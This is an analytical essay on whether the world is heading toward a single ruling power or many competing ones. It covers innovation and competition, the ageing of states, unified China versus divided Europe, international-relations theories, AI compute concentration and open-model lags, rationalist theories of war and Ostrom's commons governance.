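Suppose that a new product costs $50 million to develop and would earn $120 million. A monopolist that already earns $100 million from the old product would gain only $20 million by replacing it, which is less than the development cost, so it has no reason to do so. A newcomer would gain the whole $120 million, so it would develop the product. But if many rivals could copy the product immediately and push its earnings down to $10 million, nobody would develop it. If innovation follows this inverted U, peaking at a moderate level of competition, that is a reason to worry about having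 one power at the top, but it doesn't imply that 200 powers would do better than ten.

Governments face some of the same incentives. A ruler may block a reform that would enrich the country because it would ruin the ruler's supporters. A ruler with rivals has more to lose by doing this. The Cato Institute essay argues that governments compete for investment, trade and skilled workers, and that one that finds a better policy can get ahead, as Britain did in the nineteenth century and the "Asian Tigers" (South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore) did in the twentieth. But a badly run country can last for generations, much longer than the few years it takes a badly run firm to go bankrupt.

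Hanson acknowledges that large units also have an advantage, because they can pay for research that benefits everyone. If a project costs $20 billion and is worth $1 billion to each of 190 countries, no country acting alone would fund it, but a world government would.

A monopoly can fund great inventions and still obstruct other people's. AT&T, which had a near-monopoly of American telephone service for decades, paid for Bell Labs, where researchers invented the transistor in 1947. It also fought for years to keep customers from using the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that clipped onto the mouthpiece so that nobody else in the room could listen, until a federal court ruled against it in 1956. AT&T had to give way because the court was independent of it, whereas a world authority would answer only to courts inside its own system.

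### Do states weaken with age?

Researchers can test more directly whether governments decay by using historical records. They can take all the states that reached their 50th year, calculate the share that ended soon afterwards, and do the same for those that reached their 150th. If age makes no difference, the two shares should be about equal. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how the risk of death changes with age, is based on the same idea.

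*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) found that a premodern state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries after its foundation and then levelled off. The main dataset covers 324 states between 2000 BC and AD 1800, according to the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025), an essay by members of the team. The team found the same pattern among 291 polities in another database, and it persisted when they left out dynasties, which often end in quarrels over succession.

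Samuel Arbesman's earlier study of 42 empires instead found a constant risk, so that an empire was as likely to end at age 20 as at age 200, as Kemp (2024) reports in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*. The newer sample is much larger, but its definition of an "end" is loose enough that it can include a palace coup or Rome's change from republic to empire, when Roman power was still growing. Kemp also excluded 30 polities whose dates or status as states were too uncertain, including Venice and the Papal States. Both lasted about a thousand years, so leaving them out may make states look shorter-lived than they were.

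The statistics don't show why older states were more fragile. Scheffer and colleagues suggest environmental damage, inequality, institutions that extract wealth for a few, and growing complexity, which is close to what Hanson says about software. There is some evidence that ageing societies recover more slowly from shocks. Early European farming societies and Pueblo societies in the American south-west took longer to recover from droughts and other setbacks shortly before they collapsed. Scheffer told Resource (*Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan*, 2023) that the form of government made very little difference to survival. He also cautioned that modern technology and economic cooperation may make today's states more stable.

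Almost all of these states had rivals, so the study can't show how a state ages without them. If anything, it suggests that rivals replace ageing states rather than stop them from ageing. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* describes a simulation of the Old World's farming states in which 30% collapsed from within and neighbours annexed the rest. The largest empires all collapsed from within, because few neighbours were strong enough to invade them. The model assumes that every state eventually produces more elites than it has good positions for, so internal collapse is partly built in. But if something like it is true, a world government could end only by collapsing from within, with no neighbour to take over its territory.

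This fragility makes permanent tyranny less likely, but it also makes it less likely that a benign world authority would keep the peace indefinitely. Its collapse might come with little warning. Lawson and Oak (2014), in *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability*, modelled factions that choose between accepting the political order and rebelling at some cost. In the model, a state is least stable when its leaders are at the height of their power. They lacked precise historical data and checked the result by varying the model's assumptions.

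### Unified China and divided Europe

Scholars have argued longest over the comparison between China, which usually had one government, and Europe, which had many. Since Montesquieu in the eighteenth century, many have credited Europe's success to its political division. Jared Diamond argues that a single despot could halt innovation throughout China, while Europe had dozens or hundreds of competing centres. Yet for much of history China was the world's most economically developed region.

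*Unified China and Divided Europe* (Ko, Koyama and Sng, 2018) tries to explain why China and Europe differed in political unity and what followed. One authority ruled China for 1,008 of the 1,800 years after AD 0. Europe had 37 states in AD 600 and 114 in 1300. The paper traces this difference to the directions from which invaders came. China's main threat was nomadic horsemen from the northern steppe, while Europe faced Vikings from the north, Arabs from the south and Magyars from the east.

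In their model, each region is a line of length 1, with invaders at one end or both. Each state chooses where to put its capital and how much to invest in its army, *M*. At distance *t* from the capital, the army's strength is

*M* − *βt*²,

where *β* measures how badly distance weakens it. The army costs *θM*², so doubling the investment quadruples the bill.

Say that *β* is 4, *θ* is 1, and stopping invaders takes a strength of 1 at the frontier. If they threaten both ends, an empire with its capital in the middle needs an army of 2, which costs 4. Two states with capitals a quarter of the way in from each end need only 1.25 each, at a combined cost of about 3.1. If invaders threaten only one end, the empire can move its capital towards that end, get by with 1.25, and pay for it from the whole region's taxes. In a divided region, the exposed state would have to find the same money from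 half the taxpayers. So danger from one side favours unity, and danger from several sides favours division. (The example leaves out what the two states spend on defending themselves from each other.)

Chinese history fits the first half of this. Using data for the 2,060 years up to 1839, Ko and colleagues estimate that each additional nomadic attack per decade made unification 6.3 to 8.3 percentage points more likely in the long run. Nomads attacked about 2.5 times in an average decade.

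Their model also predicts that unity makes a region richer in good times but more fragile in bad ones. An empire with no rivals inside its region can keep a smaller army and tax people less. Competing states build large armies, which are wasteful in peacetime but protect more of the population when invaders come. In 1750 the average European paid taxes worth about 58 grams of silver a year, and the average Chinese person about 12. But China's collapses were worse. Five wars in China before 1750 killed more than five million people each, compared with two in Europe, though all such figures are very rough. China's population fell by about 30 million around the time of the Mongol invasions.

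The link to innovation is a conjecture. When craftsmen carried most technical knowledge in their heads, a disaster that killed a third of the population could also destroy skills that had taken centuries to develop. Ko and colleagues suggest that such losses help explain why China did not industrialise, although some historians think it came close in the fourteenth century. On their account, unlike Diamond's, China's problem was that it lost what it had learned, and division helped Europe by making it more resilient rather than more inventive. Libraries and computers have made such losses less likely, though a worldwide collapse might still cause them.

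There are other explanations for Europe's division and China's unity. Some historians point to Europe's mountains and coastlines, although Philip Hoffman finds that China is more mountainous on average. Hoffman gives a large role to the Catholic Church, which kept any emperor from dominating Europe, while Charles Tilly emphasises independent city-states. In China, the imperial examinations weakened the aristocratic families that might have broken up the empire. Ko and colleagues regard these explanations as additions to their own theory, which they concede can't explain why the number of states in Europe kept growing after 1100, when the outside threats had faded.

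The timing also suggests that political division alone was not enough for Europe to pull ahead. Europe stayed divided for more than a thousand years after Rome fell before it overtook China, and India was divided for long periods without industrialising first. Woodblock printing and gunpowder both appeared in China under the Tang dynasty, which ruled a unified empire. Europe and China are the only two main cases, and they differ in many ways, so comparing them can't establish that a world without rivals would stagnate. The comparison does make it plausible that the failures of a single world authority would affect everyone.

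### What rivalry costs

Europe's division into independent states placed heavy burdens on its people. They paid higher taxes, and each state had to maintain its own army, court and fortresses. They also suffered the Thirty Years' War, one of the two European wars before 1750 that killed more than five million people. Division did not protect them from the Black Death, which spread across borders.

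Rivalry is still expensive. The world's armed forces cost about $2.7 trillion in 2024, or roughly 2.5% of world output. Suppose a world authority could save all of this, but the lack of competition slowed economic growth from 2% to 1.9% a year. The slower growth would cancel out the saving after about 25 years. After a thousand years, people would be about 38% as rich as they would have been with rivalry.

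However, rivalry could destroy civilisation in the meantime. If it brings a 0.1% chance each year of a war that does so, civilisation has only a 37% chance of surviving the thousand years. In this example, a very small loss of growth and a very small yearly risk of ruin reduce expected wealth by about the same amount.

If technology has a limit, slow progress is less serious, because a world that advances at half the speed will still reach that limit eventually. Permanent stagnation is the greater worry, because a world that stops halfway would never reach the limit and might lack the means to deal with a new disease or an approaching asteroid.

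### Norms that nobody corrects

Hanson's second argument is more about culture than government. In *Our Big Oops* he argues that natural selection keeps human cultures healthy, much as it does species, but only if cultures vary enough and face enough pressure to keep up with changes in their surroundings and with their own random drift. Three hundred years ago the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures. They changed slowly, and those that developed harmful customs soon gave way to their neighbours because of war, famine and disease. Since then they have merged into a few hundred national cultures and then, among the world's elites, into one. Cultures now rarely die, while the world economy doubles in less than twenty years.

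He thinks innovation is faster than ever in things anyone can try, such as a new phone or a new way of running a shop. He sees the danger in norms that people can't easily change alone, such as when others expect them to marry or how many children seem normal. His main example is low fertility. If current trends continue, he expects the world's population and economy to peak and decline, and innovation then to stop. Insular religious groups such as the Amish would eventually make up most of the world's population. There are roughly 400,000 Amish today, and their number doubles about every twenty years. At that rate there would be 13 billion in three centuries.

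Hanson calls norms "harmful" when they make a group less likely to survive. He thinks modern people are returning to the habits of foragers, and his examples include more leisure and democracy and less war and religion. Such norms may be good for the people who live by them, but Hanson argues that lineages with these norms disappear, and so can't achieve anything else they want in the long run. Value erosion is the reverse problem, in which selection is so strong that it removes what people love. Selection strong enough to correct the norms that worry Hanson might also eliminate some that people would fight to keep.

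People can also correct a norm without waiting for a culture to die out. Smoking declined in many countries after researchers showed that it causes cancer. Fertility has been much harder to change. South Korea has spent heavily to encourage births and still has one of the lowest birth rates in the world.

Hanson admits that splitting the world into insular groups would be hard to enforce and would slow innovation, because inventions spread through contact. *Paradox of diversity* cites research that points to a similar trade-off, in which people with too few connections have too few others to learn from, while too many connections lead to conformity and reduce the variety of ideas. The world's elites grew alike without a world government, but such a government could reduce cultural variety further by imposing the same schools and family laws on the groups that still differ.

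Hanson used to take some comfort in the incompetence of governments, because he expected that a world government of any existing kind would manage badly, meet resistance and probably not last long. *Beware Competent World Govt* describes a scenario he had missed, in which a world government lasts because it uses *futarchy*. In this system, which Hanson invented, a government adopts measurable goals and betting markets estimate which policies would achieve them. If it worked, it might make a world government practical. He had earlier suggested that a futarchy with the right long-term goal could prevent civilisation from collapsing. But one with the goals of preserving itself for as long as possible and keeping its residents happy might achieve both. It could prevent any rival from arising while the population shrank comfortably towards extinction.

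In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, Hanson warns that futarchy, which he invented, would lead to a lot more government if it were as good as he hopes. No country has tried it, but the scenario shows that there is still a gap in the argument about rot. An authority could keep its laws simple and its officials honest and still stagnate, because it could efficiently pursue bad goals for centuries.

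### Competition inside one authority

A singleton that kept many different societies within itself, as Bostrom suggests, would be more like Hanson's biosphere than a human bureaucracy. Provinces could try different taxes, schools and farming methods, and people could move to the provinces where these worked.

China shows that this can succeed. In 1978 villagers in Xiaogang, in Anhui province, secretly and illegally divided their commune's land among their households. Harvests rose, provincial leaders protected the practice, and within about five years it had spread to almost the whole country. But the same government had forced farmers into communes twenty years earlier, and famine had followed across the country. Its leaders could also see how far their neighbours had pulled ahead, and Deng Xiaoping visited Japan and Singapore in 1978. Competition with other countries may have been part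 of why Beijing was willing to adopt the better policy that emerged from competition between provinces.

A world authority would often have respectable reasons to end such experiments. When provinces compete by cutting taxes, each may end up with too little money for schools and hospitals. Independent countries also want to limit tax competition, and some 140 governments have endorsed a minimum tax of 15% on multinational firms. The Cato Institute essay condemns this tax as an attack on useful competition, while supporters defend it as the solution to a coordination problem. Any of these governments can still refuse the tax because they are independent, an option that provinces under a world authority would not have. The essay adds that the central governments of the United States, Canada and Australia have gained power over time, and that crises tend to break constitutional limits.

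By definition, a singleton can stop any threat to its supremacy, so competition beneath it lasts only as long as it allows. Its founders could try to protect that competition permanently, perhaps with AI systems of the kind Finnveden and colleagues describe, whose goals never change. But nobody could then correct the founders' mistakes about which kinds of competition to protect. Alternatively, the provinces could keep enough military power to resist the centre. Their freedom to experiment would no longer depend on the centre's goodwill, but they could also fight each other.

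## Is the world heading towards one ruling power or many?

People once lived in foraging bands of a few dozen. Chiefdoms came later, then city-states and nation states, and countries now also belong to regional alliances and international bodies. Bostrom extrapolates from this trend to the *singleton hypothesis*, that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He considers the question open but thinks it is more likely true than not. The hypothesis has no deadline, so continued rivalry could not refute it, however long it lasted. It also requires more than a united Earth, because Bostrom does not count a world government as a singleton if there are independent space colonies within reach.

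Assadi describes a similar trend in biology. Single cells came first, followed by simple animals such as sponges, then animals with specialised organs, and then social groups such as ant colonies and wolf packs. But he also observes that no state has ever ruled the whole world and no organism has ever contained all life, at least not since the very beginning of life. Political units have become much larger, but there have always been several of them.

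The recent record doesn't clearly point towards fewer states. The United Nations began with 51 members in 1945 and now has 193, largely because empires broke up. But these countries share far more institutions than the old empires did, so the trend looks different depending on whether one counts states or the ties between them.

A world state could also break up. Assadi points out that if one lasted a million years and then dissolved into competing successors, it would have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time Earth can still support life. If that time is about a billion years, the fraction is 0.1%. Bostrom's hypothesis could therefore be true even if competition shaped nearly all of the future.

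Bostrom expects better surveillance, communications and AI to make a singleton easier to create. But cryptography could make one harder to create, at least if it relies on strong central control, because people could hide more of their lives and business from it.

### What theories of international relations predict

Jebari and Adler (2025) argue in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* that several prominent theories of international relations predict some form of world unity. They define a "world system of governance" as a set of global institutions that greatly reduces the risk of war between states, has accepted authority to settle their disputes, and makes cooperation much easier. A world state would qualify, but so would a voluntary union of sovereign countries.

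Realists, who think that states care above all about their own survival, have mostly rejected the idea of a world state. Nuclear weapons changed some of their minds, because even a small state with them can destroy a large one. In 1947 James Burnham predicted that the bomb would lead either to the destruction of civilisation or to a world empire with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. Daniel Deudney also thinks that states can no longer protect themselves alone, but he doesn't want to put all the weapons under one authority. He proposes requiring several separate authorities to agree before anyone could use them.

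Alexander Wendt goes further and calls a world state inevitable, guessing that it will take about 200 years. He is a constructivist, meaning he explains what states do largely by shared ideas such as honour and recognition. People and states want others to recognise them as equals, sometimes enough to risk their security for it. Unequal recognition doesn't last, because the subordinate side resists and the dominant side gets little satisfaction from the respect of people it looks down on. States that respect each other could later stop, so Wendt concludes that only a world state that nobody can leave could guarantee recognition. However, the wish for recognition has also broken up large states. Many of the countries that joined the United Nations after 1945 exist because their people wanted recognition through a state of their own.

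Liberal theorists expect a gentler process because trade makes war more expensive, institutions are easier to keep than to replace, and democracies seldom fight each other. The result would be a worldwide union as closely connected as the European Union, with no world state above it. Jebari and Adler note that trade grew from about 25% of world output in 1972 to 63% in 2022, and that treaties and international courts have multiplied. But nearly all of the trade growth had happened by 2008, and Britain's departure from the European Union in 2020 showed that members of such a union can still leave.

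John Mearsheimer, a leading realist, thinks the prediction is wrong. He argues that powerful states use institutions to pursue their own interests, so others will not peacefully submit to them, and that oceans make it too difficult for any state to conquer the world by force. Jebari and Adler reply that nuclear-powered fleets, satellites, long-range drones and cyberattacks have made distance less important. Their reply weakens his point about oceans, but striking a distant country is much easier than governing it, and oceans also hide the nuclear submarines whose weapons deter conquest.

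Jebari and Adler do not say which form of unity is most likely. They treat the forms as similar because they think any of them would reduce the risk of human extinction. But the differences are crucial to the singleton hypothesis, because only Burnham's empire and Wendt's world state would clearly have a single agency able to put down any challenge. The paper is therefore better evidence for closer cooperation than for a single ruler.

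A global catastrophe could happen before Wendt's world state forms. Jebari and Adler cite Toby Ord's estimate that humanity has about a one-in-six chance of extinction or irreversible collapse this century. If the risk were the same next century, the total would be about 31% over the two centuries Wendt allows for a world state to form.

### Merger, imitation and conquest

Governments might create a world authority voluntarily by giving more and more power to international bodies. Assadi's example is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help if it finds they are trying to build a bomb, but can't force a government to comply. If such bodies could enforce their decisions directly, Assadi would count them as a world government.

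A catastrophe could speed up the move towards one ruling power. Bostrom notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations, which he considers the most ambitious attempts so far at limited world government, both grew out of world wars. But neither could overrule the great powers, and the Baruch Plan to put atomic energy under international control failed within two years of Hiroshima. Governments may be more willing to cooperate when they are afraid, but they are also less willing to give up their weapons.

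A world government could also develop without a formal merger. Hanson thinks the increasingly unified global elite might gradually become one. Assadi points to the similar rules on human cloning in very different countries. Countries can agree on cloning fairly easily, because a country that bans it loses little if others don't. Officials may still disagree completely about missiles, even if they read the same journals and attend the same conferences.

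A new religion or ideology might unite people whom existing institutions can't. Assadi imagines someone in AD 600 asking whether any state would ever control all of the Middle East and North Africa. The obvious candidates were the Persian and Byzantine empires. Hardly anyone could have foreseen Islam, whose followers conquered most of the region within about a century.

Conquest is the remaining route, and a large difference in economic growth could make it possible. Assadi says the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15% and turned it from a politically marginal country into a leading military power. He suggests a similar acceleration might take a country from about 15%, roughly the share he gives for China and the United States today, to perhaps 95%.

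That comparison overstates what Britain achieved. By Assadi's figures, Britain's economy became about 17 times larger relative to the rest of the world. The same growth would take a country from 15% of world output to about three-quarters, but to reach 95% it would have to grow more than 100-fold relative to the rest of the world. And although Britain built the largest empire in history, it never came close to conquering the other great powers.

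A country might gain such a lead because its own growth speeds up or because its rivals stop growing. If it grew by 3% a year while everyone else stagnated, it would take about 160 years to go from 15% to 95%. At 30% a year it would take about 18.

Assadi notes that some standard economic models allow growth that fast if machines can do all the work. Growth would then depend only on investment, and growth would itself fund more investment. AGI might also redesign itself and become better at doing so each time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that the total intellectual work done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the total done by humans, so research should speed up enormously once the two are of similar size. But it also argues that progress is likely to be slower where researchers need long or expensive experiments. A lead in software might therefore take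 years to become a lead in factories or weapons, and other countries could begin their own acceleration in the meantime.

The lead needed for conquest depends on the *offence-defence balance*, which is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with how hard it is to defend. North Korea's economy is about one-twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery aimed at Seoul give it far more than one-twentieth of South Korea's influence. Similarly, a coalition with 5% of world output might be able to hold off one with 95%. But if a single country learned to block nuclear missiles, it might be able to conquer the others even if its share of world wealth stayed the same.

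### Three ways to escape competition

Assadi uses these possibilities to judge how likely an evolutionary future is, meaning one shaped by competition rather than choice. He sees three possible ways to avoid it. A world government could ban practices that give a competitive advantage but that people don't want. Independent powers could coordinate strongly enough to enforce such a ban on each other. Finally, defence could be so much easier than attack that each society could safely ignore its rivals.

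If an evolutionary future is certain when all three are absent, its probability must be at least as high as the probability that all three are absent:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

This is only a lower bound because a way to escape the competition may exist and still go unused. For example, a world government might collapse before it could stop the competition, or might allow it to continue.

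Suppose, for illustration, that the three chances are 50%, 60% and 50%. Multiplying them gives a lower bound of 15%. Other guesses give very different results.

| Example | No world government | No strong coordination, given that | No strong defensive advantage, given both | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration above | 50% | 60% | 50% | 15% |
| Pessimistic about all three | 90% | 90% | 90% | 73% |
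| Fairly confident of each | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.8% |
| Almost certain that defence will win | 90% | 90% | 1% | 0.8% |

Assadi wants to show how confident a person must be to dismiss the danger. They must either think each escape is fairly likely if the previous ones have failed, or be almost certain of one of them. He doesn't argue for any particular number.

The second and third probabilities must take the earlier failures into account. For example, a strong advantage for defence would make world conquest harder, so the lack of a world government is some evidence that defence is strong. Ignoring this could lead someone to overestimate the last probability.

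The bound also assumes that nothing besides the three escapes could prevent an evolutionary future. Assadi finds it hard to see what else could, but competition might be too weak to change what people value, or technology might keep changing the conditions of competition before any way of life could win. If an evolutionary future were only 70% likely without the three escapes, the illustrative bound would fall from 15% to 10.5%.

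The calculation also assumes that humanity doesn't first go extinct or lose control to AI. If there is a 20% chance that one of these happens, the original 15% becomes 12%. None of these figures is the probability of a bad future, because under Assadi's definition, an unchosen future can still be good.

### Is AI concentrating or spreading power?

AI could produce the kind of uneven growth that makes conquest possible, especially if the leader can use its AI to extend its lead. A few companies already own most of the chips that run AI. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

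No single developer dominates, however. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent what they need from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI used computing power equal to about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that much of the world's AI computing power was still outside the top laboratories, although the laboratories' share might grow greatly within a few years.

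Joining this group will become increasingly expensive. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, more than 20 times what it spent in all of 2023.

All of these companies are American, and five rival companies under one government protect much less against a singleton than five rival governments would. China is the only other country near the front, and it is short of advanced chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. Huawei also lacks the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

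AI has also begun to speed up AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR thinks AI caused most of the acceleration, and ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training.

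This would favour the leader if its best models stayed private and helped it build the next ones. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. It also removed details from METR's report. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish explained in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* that this was partly because they might give others "a road map" for going faster. But METR studied only Anthropic. If its rivals are speeding up just as much, Anthropic's lead may not be growing.

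Falling prices, by contrast, let far more people use a given AI capability. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research finding that the cost of getting a correct answer fell about 25-fold a year on one mathematics test but only about threefold on another. Even a tenfold annual fall would cut the price of a $1,000 task to $1 in three years. But this doesn't necessarily narrow the gap between these users and the leader, which can run more copies of its best model for the same money.

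Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, spread capability more directly. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best of them had lagged behind the best closed models by an average of four months since January. In October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the lag in cyber capabilities was six to seven months, and the leading open model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Chinese developers are evidently not years behind, despite China's shortage of chips.

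The true lag may be longer than four months. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the gap on private benchmarks is probably more accurate. Both gaps also leave out models that companies use internally but haven't released.

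If developers stop publishing their weights, people outside the big companies might still get advanced models by pooling computers over the internet to train their own. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes this *decentralised* training from *distributed* training, in which one company spreads the work over several of its own data centres. Both rely on methods that let each site work alone for longer before sharing its results, which can cut communication by a factor of 500. Distributed training helps the leading companies, because a company that can't get enough electricity in one place can use several.

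Decentralised training has grown quickly from a tiny base. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that the computing power used by the largest decentralised projects grew about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the leading companies, but was still only about a thousandth of that used for the largest models. If both trends continued, the projects would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch doubts this will happen this decade, because volunteers and small firms would have to assemble an enormous number of chips. According to Import AI's *ImportAI 449*, Covenant 72B, which about 20 separate participants trained over the internet, resembles the models of 2023 or 2024. Kryś and colleagues expect large companies to stay ahead because they can quickly adopt any useful method the smaller projects invent.

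The evidence suggests that AI capabilities spread within months or a few years, but that a few companies, mostly in one country, hold the newest ones. If the leading companies' progress has doubled in speed, a four-month lag now represents as much progress as an eight-month lag did before. Followers could therefore stay the same number of months behind and still fall further behind in what their AI can do.

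A lead of that kind would create a singleton only if its owner could use it to disarm everyone else before they caught up. Today, a nuclear-armed country can still deter an attack even if its AI is a year out of date. An AI that could find every missile submarine or stop every warhead would remove that protection, and the spread of last year's models would do little to restore it.

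## Can independent powers solve shared problems without a ruler?

If no power gains a lead large enough to disarm the others, they will have to deal with arms races and dangerous technologies by agreement. Assadi lists strong coordination of this kind as one of three ways to escape an evolutionary future. Sovereign states keep a great many promises even though nobody can force them to, and two states on the brink of war have a good reason to settle, because both would lose lives and money by fighting.

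In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argues that the lack of a world government isn't enough to explain war. An explanation must also show why the two sides didn't find a settlement they both preferred to war, or didn't trust one they found. He sees two main obstacles when leaders are rational. Each side may be unable to credibly tell the other what it knows about its own strength or determination, or one side may be unable to credibly promise to keep the deal.

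### Bargaining over a prize of 100

Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a territory worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, but each would suffer losses worth 10 whoever won. On average, fighting is worth 50 − 10 = 40 to each. They can therefore settle on any division that gives each at least 40.

More generally, if A would win with probability *p*, and war would cost A and B the fractions *a* and *b* of the prize, both prefer peace when A's share lies between

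*p* − *a* and *p* + *b*.

The width of this range is *a* + *b*, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. Fearon assumes that leaders don't enjoy gambling with their countries and that they can divide the prize or compensate whoever goes without it. Some prizes, such as a throne, are hard to divide, but Powell (2006) argues that these cases are really commitment problems too. Two states could draw lots for a throne, but the loser might fight anyway.

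The room for a deal disappears if both sides are too confident. If each thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, each values war at 70, and no division of 100 can give both of them 70. They could correct the mistake by sharing what they know, but each gains by exaggerating its strength, so neither believes the other. In 1904 Russia's leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at about 50%. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved, but it couldn't convince the Russians without revealing how it planned to win. The Russians expected Japan to back down and conceded too little.

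States also hide their strength. In *Rationalist Theories of War*, Branislav Slantchev describes how, in 1950, American planes and spies looked for signs that China would defend North Korea. They found none, so American forces marched north into a hidden Chinese army. China had moved more than 300,000 soldiers by night. Showing them might have kept the Americans out, but it might also have led the American air force to bomb them.

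Even if both sides agree on the odds, one may not know how much the other minds fighting. Say A thinks war would harm B by either 10 or 40, with equal probability. If A demands 60, B will accept either way. If A demands 90, B will give in if the harm would be 40 and fight if it would be 10, and fighting leaves A with 40. The larger demand is worth 65 to A on average, so A rationally accepts a 50% chance of war. B can't prevent this by announcing that it is ready to fight, because it would say so even if it weren't. Mobilising its army would be more convincing, since a bluffing state might not dare to, but it could also start the war.

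### When power is about to shift

Now suppose that both sides know everything, but A is growing stronger and will have a 90% chance of winning next year. Fighting will then be worth 80 to A and nothing to B, so A will be able to demand almost all the territory. If most of the territory's value lies in the years to come, B can expect 40 from fighting now and almost nothing from waiting, so it attacks. A can't commit to leaving B 45 forever, though both would be better off if it could.

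B attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept once A is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. Fearon cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 had begun as a preventive war. A rising state can sometimes avoid such a war by giving up part of its future strength, for instance by compensating its rival with territory.

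Advanced AI could produce an unusually large shift in power. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state develops superintelligence and concludes that the risk of a pre-emptive war is significant, mainly because of the commitment problem.

An advantage from striking first can also make any deal impossible to keep. If whoever attacks first has a 65% chance of winning, a surprise attack is worth 55 to each side, and no deal can give both of them 55. Fearon doubts that this often causes wars on its own, since the European powers had lived in peace with the same weapons until July 1914. But a smaller advantage still narrows the range of workable deals, which makes bluffing and misjudgement more dangerous.

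### What the fishermen of Alanya did

A court with enough power could make both states disclose their strength and could hold A to its promise. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had found substitutes for such a court. Her best-known example is Alanya, a town on the Turkish coast where about 100 fishermen worked from small boats. By the early 1970s they were fighting over the best spots, sometimes violently.

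After more than a decade of trial and error, Alanya's fishermen arrived at a lottery. Each September they listed the fishing sites, spaced so that nets at one didn't block the fish from the next, and drew lots for them. Every day, each boat moved one site east until January, then one site west until May, so everybody got a turn at the best sites. If a fisherman sneaked into a good site, the boat whose turn it was would already be there or on its way, so enforcing the rules took almost no effort. According to SES Library's *Alanya Coastal Fishery*, cheats faced social sanctions and sometimes threats of violence, though the agreement wasn't legally binding.

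Other Turkish fisheries did worse. SuperSummary's guide to Ostrom's book says that Bodrum and the Bay of Izmir suffered from overfishing. Alanya's problem was also easier than most. Its lottery decided where each boat fished but didn't limit the catch. The SES Library found no later account of how the lottery fared. The fishermen also weren't entirely without a ruler. They left a copy of their agreement with the mayor and the local police, and the state would presumably have imprisoned anyone who killed a rival over a fishing spot.

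Ostrom used the example of two herders sharing a meadow to show that a poorly informed ruler can be worse than none. Each herder earns 10 if both hold back and nothing if both overgraze. If only one overgrazes, that herder earns 11 and the other loses 1. An official who fines every overgrazer 2 solves the problem. But an official with poor information may fine only 70% of overgrazers, and wrongly fine 30% of herders who hold back. If one herder holds back, the other now earns an average of 9.6 by overgrazing and 9.4 by holding back, so both overgraze. Each then loses 1.4 on average, whereas without an official they would earn nothing. To prevent this, the official has to be right more than 75% of the time.

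### Ozone, tuna and missiles

A hundred fishermen who meet in the same coffee house are very different from 190 governments, but *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons*, which Ostrom wrote with Michael McGinnis, argues that the underlying logic is similar. Stern (2011), in *Design Principles for Global Commons*, agrees that much of this logic also applies to global resources and the risks of new technologies, but thinks Ostrom's list of conditions for lasting self-government needs some changes.

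The best evidence that independent powers can solve a global problem without a ruler is the agreement to protect the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed that CFCs, chemicals common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and by 2009 every country had ratified it. CFC production fell rapidly. In 2022 scientists advising the United Nations expected the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066.

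*Governing the invisible commons* (Epstein, Pérez and colleagues, 2014) describes how poor the prospects looked for protecting the ozone layer. The gases that damage it spread everywhere, so cuts in one country were useless if production moved to another. Some of the gases last for centuries, so most of the negotiators wouldn't live to see the benefit. But a few companies in the United States and Europe made much of the supply. One of them, DuPont, stopped opposing regulation after investing in substitutes, because it expected to lead the market for them. Poorer countries got more time and a fund to help with their costs, and a secretariat collected figures on what each country produced.

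The negotiators also had a good way to measure the problem. They rated each chemical by how much ozone it could destroy and dealt with the worst first. Governments have no comparable measure of how dangerous a rival's missile, laboratory or AI model is.

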